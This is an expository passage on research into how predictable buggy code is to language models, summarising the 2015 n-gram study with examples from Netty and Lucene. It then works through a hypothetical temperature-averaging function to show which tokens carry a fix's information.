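Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, studied errors that a compiler doesn't catch. They collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects, counting deleted lines as buggy and added lines as fixed, and measured each line's loss with an n-gram model that had a cache. In fixes that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines averaged about 1.7 bits per token more than other lines, and fixing them lowered the loss by about 1.6 bits. When they included fixes that deleted up to 30 lines, these differences shrank to about 0.8 and 0.6 bits, perhaps because large fixes also change many lines that contain no error.

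Part of the difference may have other causes. Unusual code may contain more bugs because programmers understand it less well. The researchers also identified fixes by searching for words such as "bug" and "issue" in programmers' notes. Comparing a line before and after its repair gives better evidence, since both versions do the same job in the same place.

These figures are averages per token. A fix often makes a line longer, so it can make the code more predictable per token and still add to the total loss on the document. In one example from Netty, a networking library, a programmer replaced the method "setSuccess" with "trySuccess", which already appeared three times in the file. The average fell from 5.96 to 1.34 bits per token, and the total for the seven-token line fell from about 42 bits to 9. In Lucene, a search library, the faulty line created a directory without checking whether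 this had worked. The repaired line checks, and reports an error if it failed. The average fell from 9.21 to 5.34 bits per token, but the line grew from 6 tokens to about 18, so the total rose from about 55 bits to 96.

Some buggy code is more predictable than the correct code. In one example, a programmer copied a line from elsewhere and forgot to change "maxChunkSize" to "maxHeaderSize". The n-gram model assigned the copied line a high probability, and correcting it raised the average surprisal by 5.75 bits per token.

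Later papers, including *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) and *CodeBERT-nt* (2022), took up the idea with neural networks. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a current language model. Such a model may detect from the rest of the file that "maxChunkSize" is the wrong variable, which an n-gram model can't do. Ray and colleagues also used the tokens on both sides of each position, while a language model uses only the tokens to the left.

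### Which tokens carry a fix

Consider a short function that calculates the average temperature at a weather station:

```python
def mean_temperature(station):
    readings = fetch(station)
    readings = [r for r in readings if r != -9999]
    if not readings:
        return None
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

Suppose the programmer first wrote only the lines that fetch the readings and divide their sum by their count. She ran the function on a station with 24 readings and got an average of −2,491 degrees. Eighteen readings averaged 12 degrees, but the station had recorded the other six as −9999, its code for a missing value. She added the line that filters these out. The function then crashed on a station with no valid readings, because Python can't divide by zero, so she added a check that returned 0. A colleague who reviewed the code asked for "None" instead, since 0 looks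 like a real temperature.

The published function shows none of this. The fixes take up only three of its lines, and a few tokens in those lines contain most of the new information. At the start of the third line, a model that predicts the function will return its answer there will give "readings" a low probability. The next difficult token is −9999, which nothing in the function implies, so a model can't deduce it unless the context describes the data. But many weather archives use the same number, and a model trained on them may give it a probability of 30%, for a loss of 1.2 nats. If the station had used −7312, almost any model would have a very high loss.

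Predicting the check for an empty list requires no outside facts. A model can infer from the function's name that the function will divide by the number of readings, and that this number could be zero. It has to infer this before seeing the division, because the check comes first. The programmer noticed the problem only after a crash, but a good predictor could anticipate it in two or three steps.

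The choice between 0 and "None" depends partly on what the colleague asked for. If both are equally likely, the loss is 0.69 nats. But other parts of the program may make the choice predictable. If similar functions nearby already return "None", for example, a model could predict "None" without knowing that the colleague asked for it.

A low loss on the check would still be weak evidence that the model had predicted the crash. Programmers write "if not readings" so often that a model could predict it just because it is common. An experimenter could test this by renaming the function to suggest that it returns a total instead of an average. An empty list wouldn't crash a function that computes a total, since Python gives its sum as zero. If the model still gave the check as high a probability, it would probably be repeating a common pattern.
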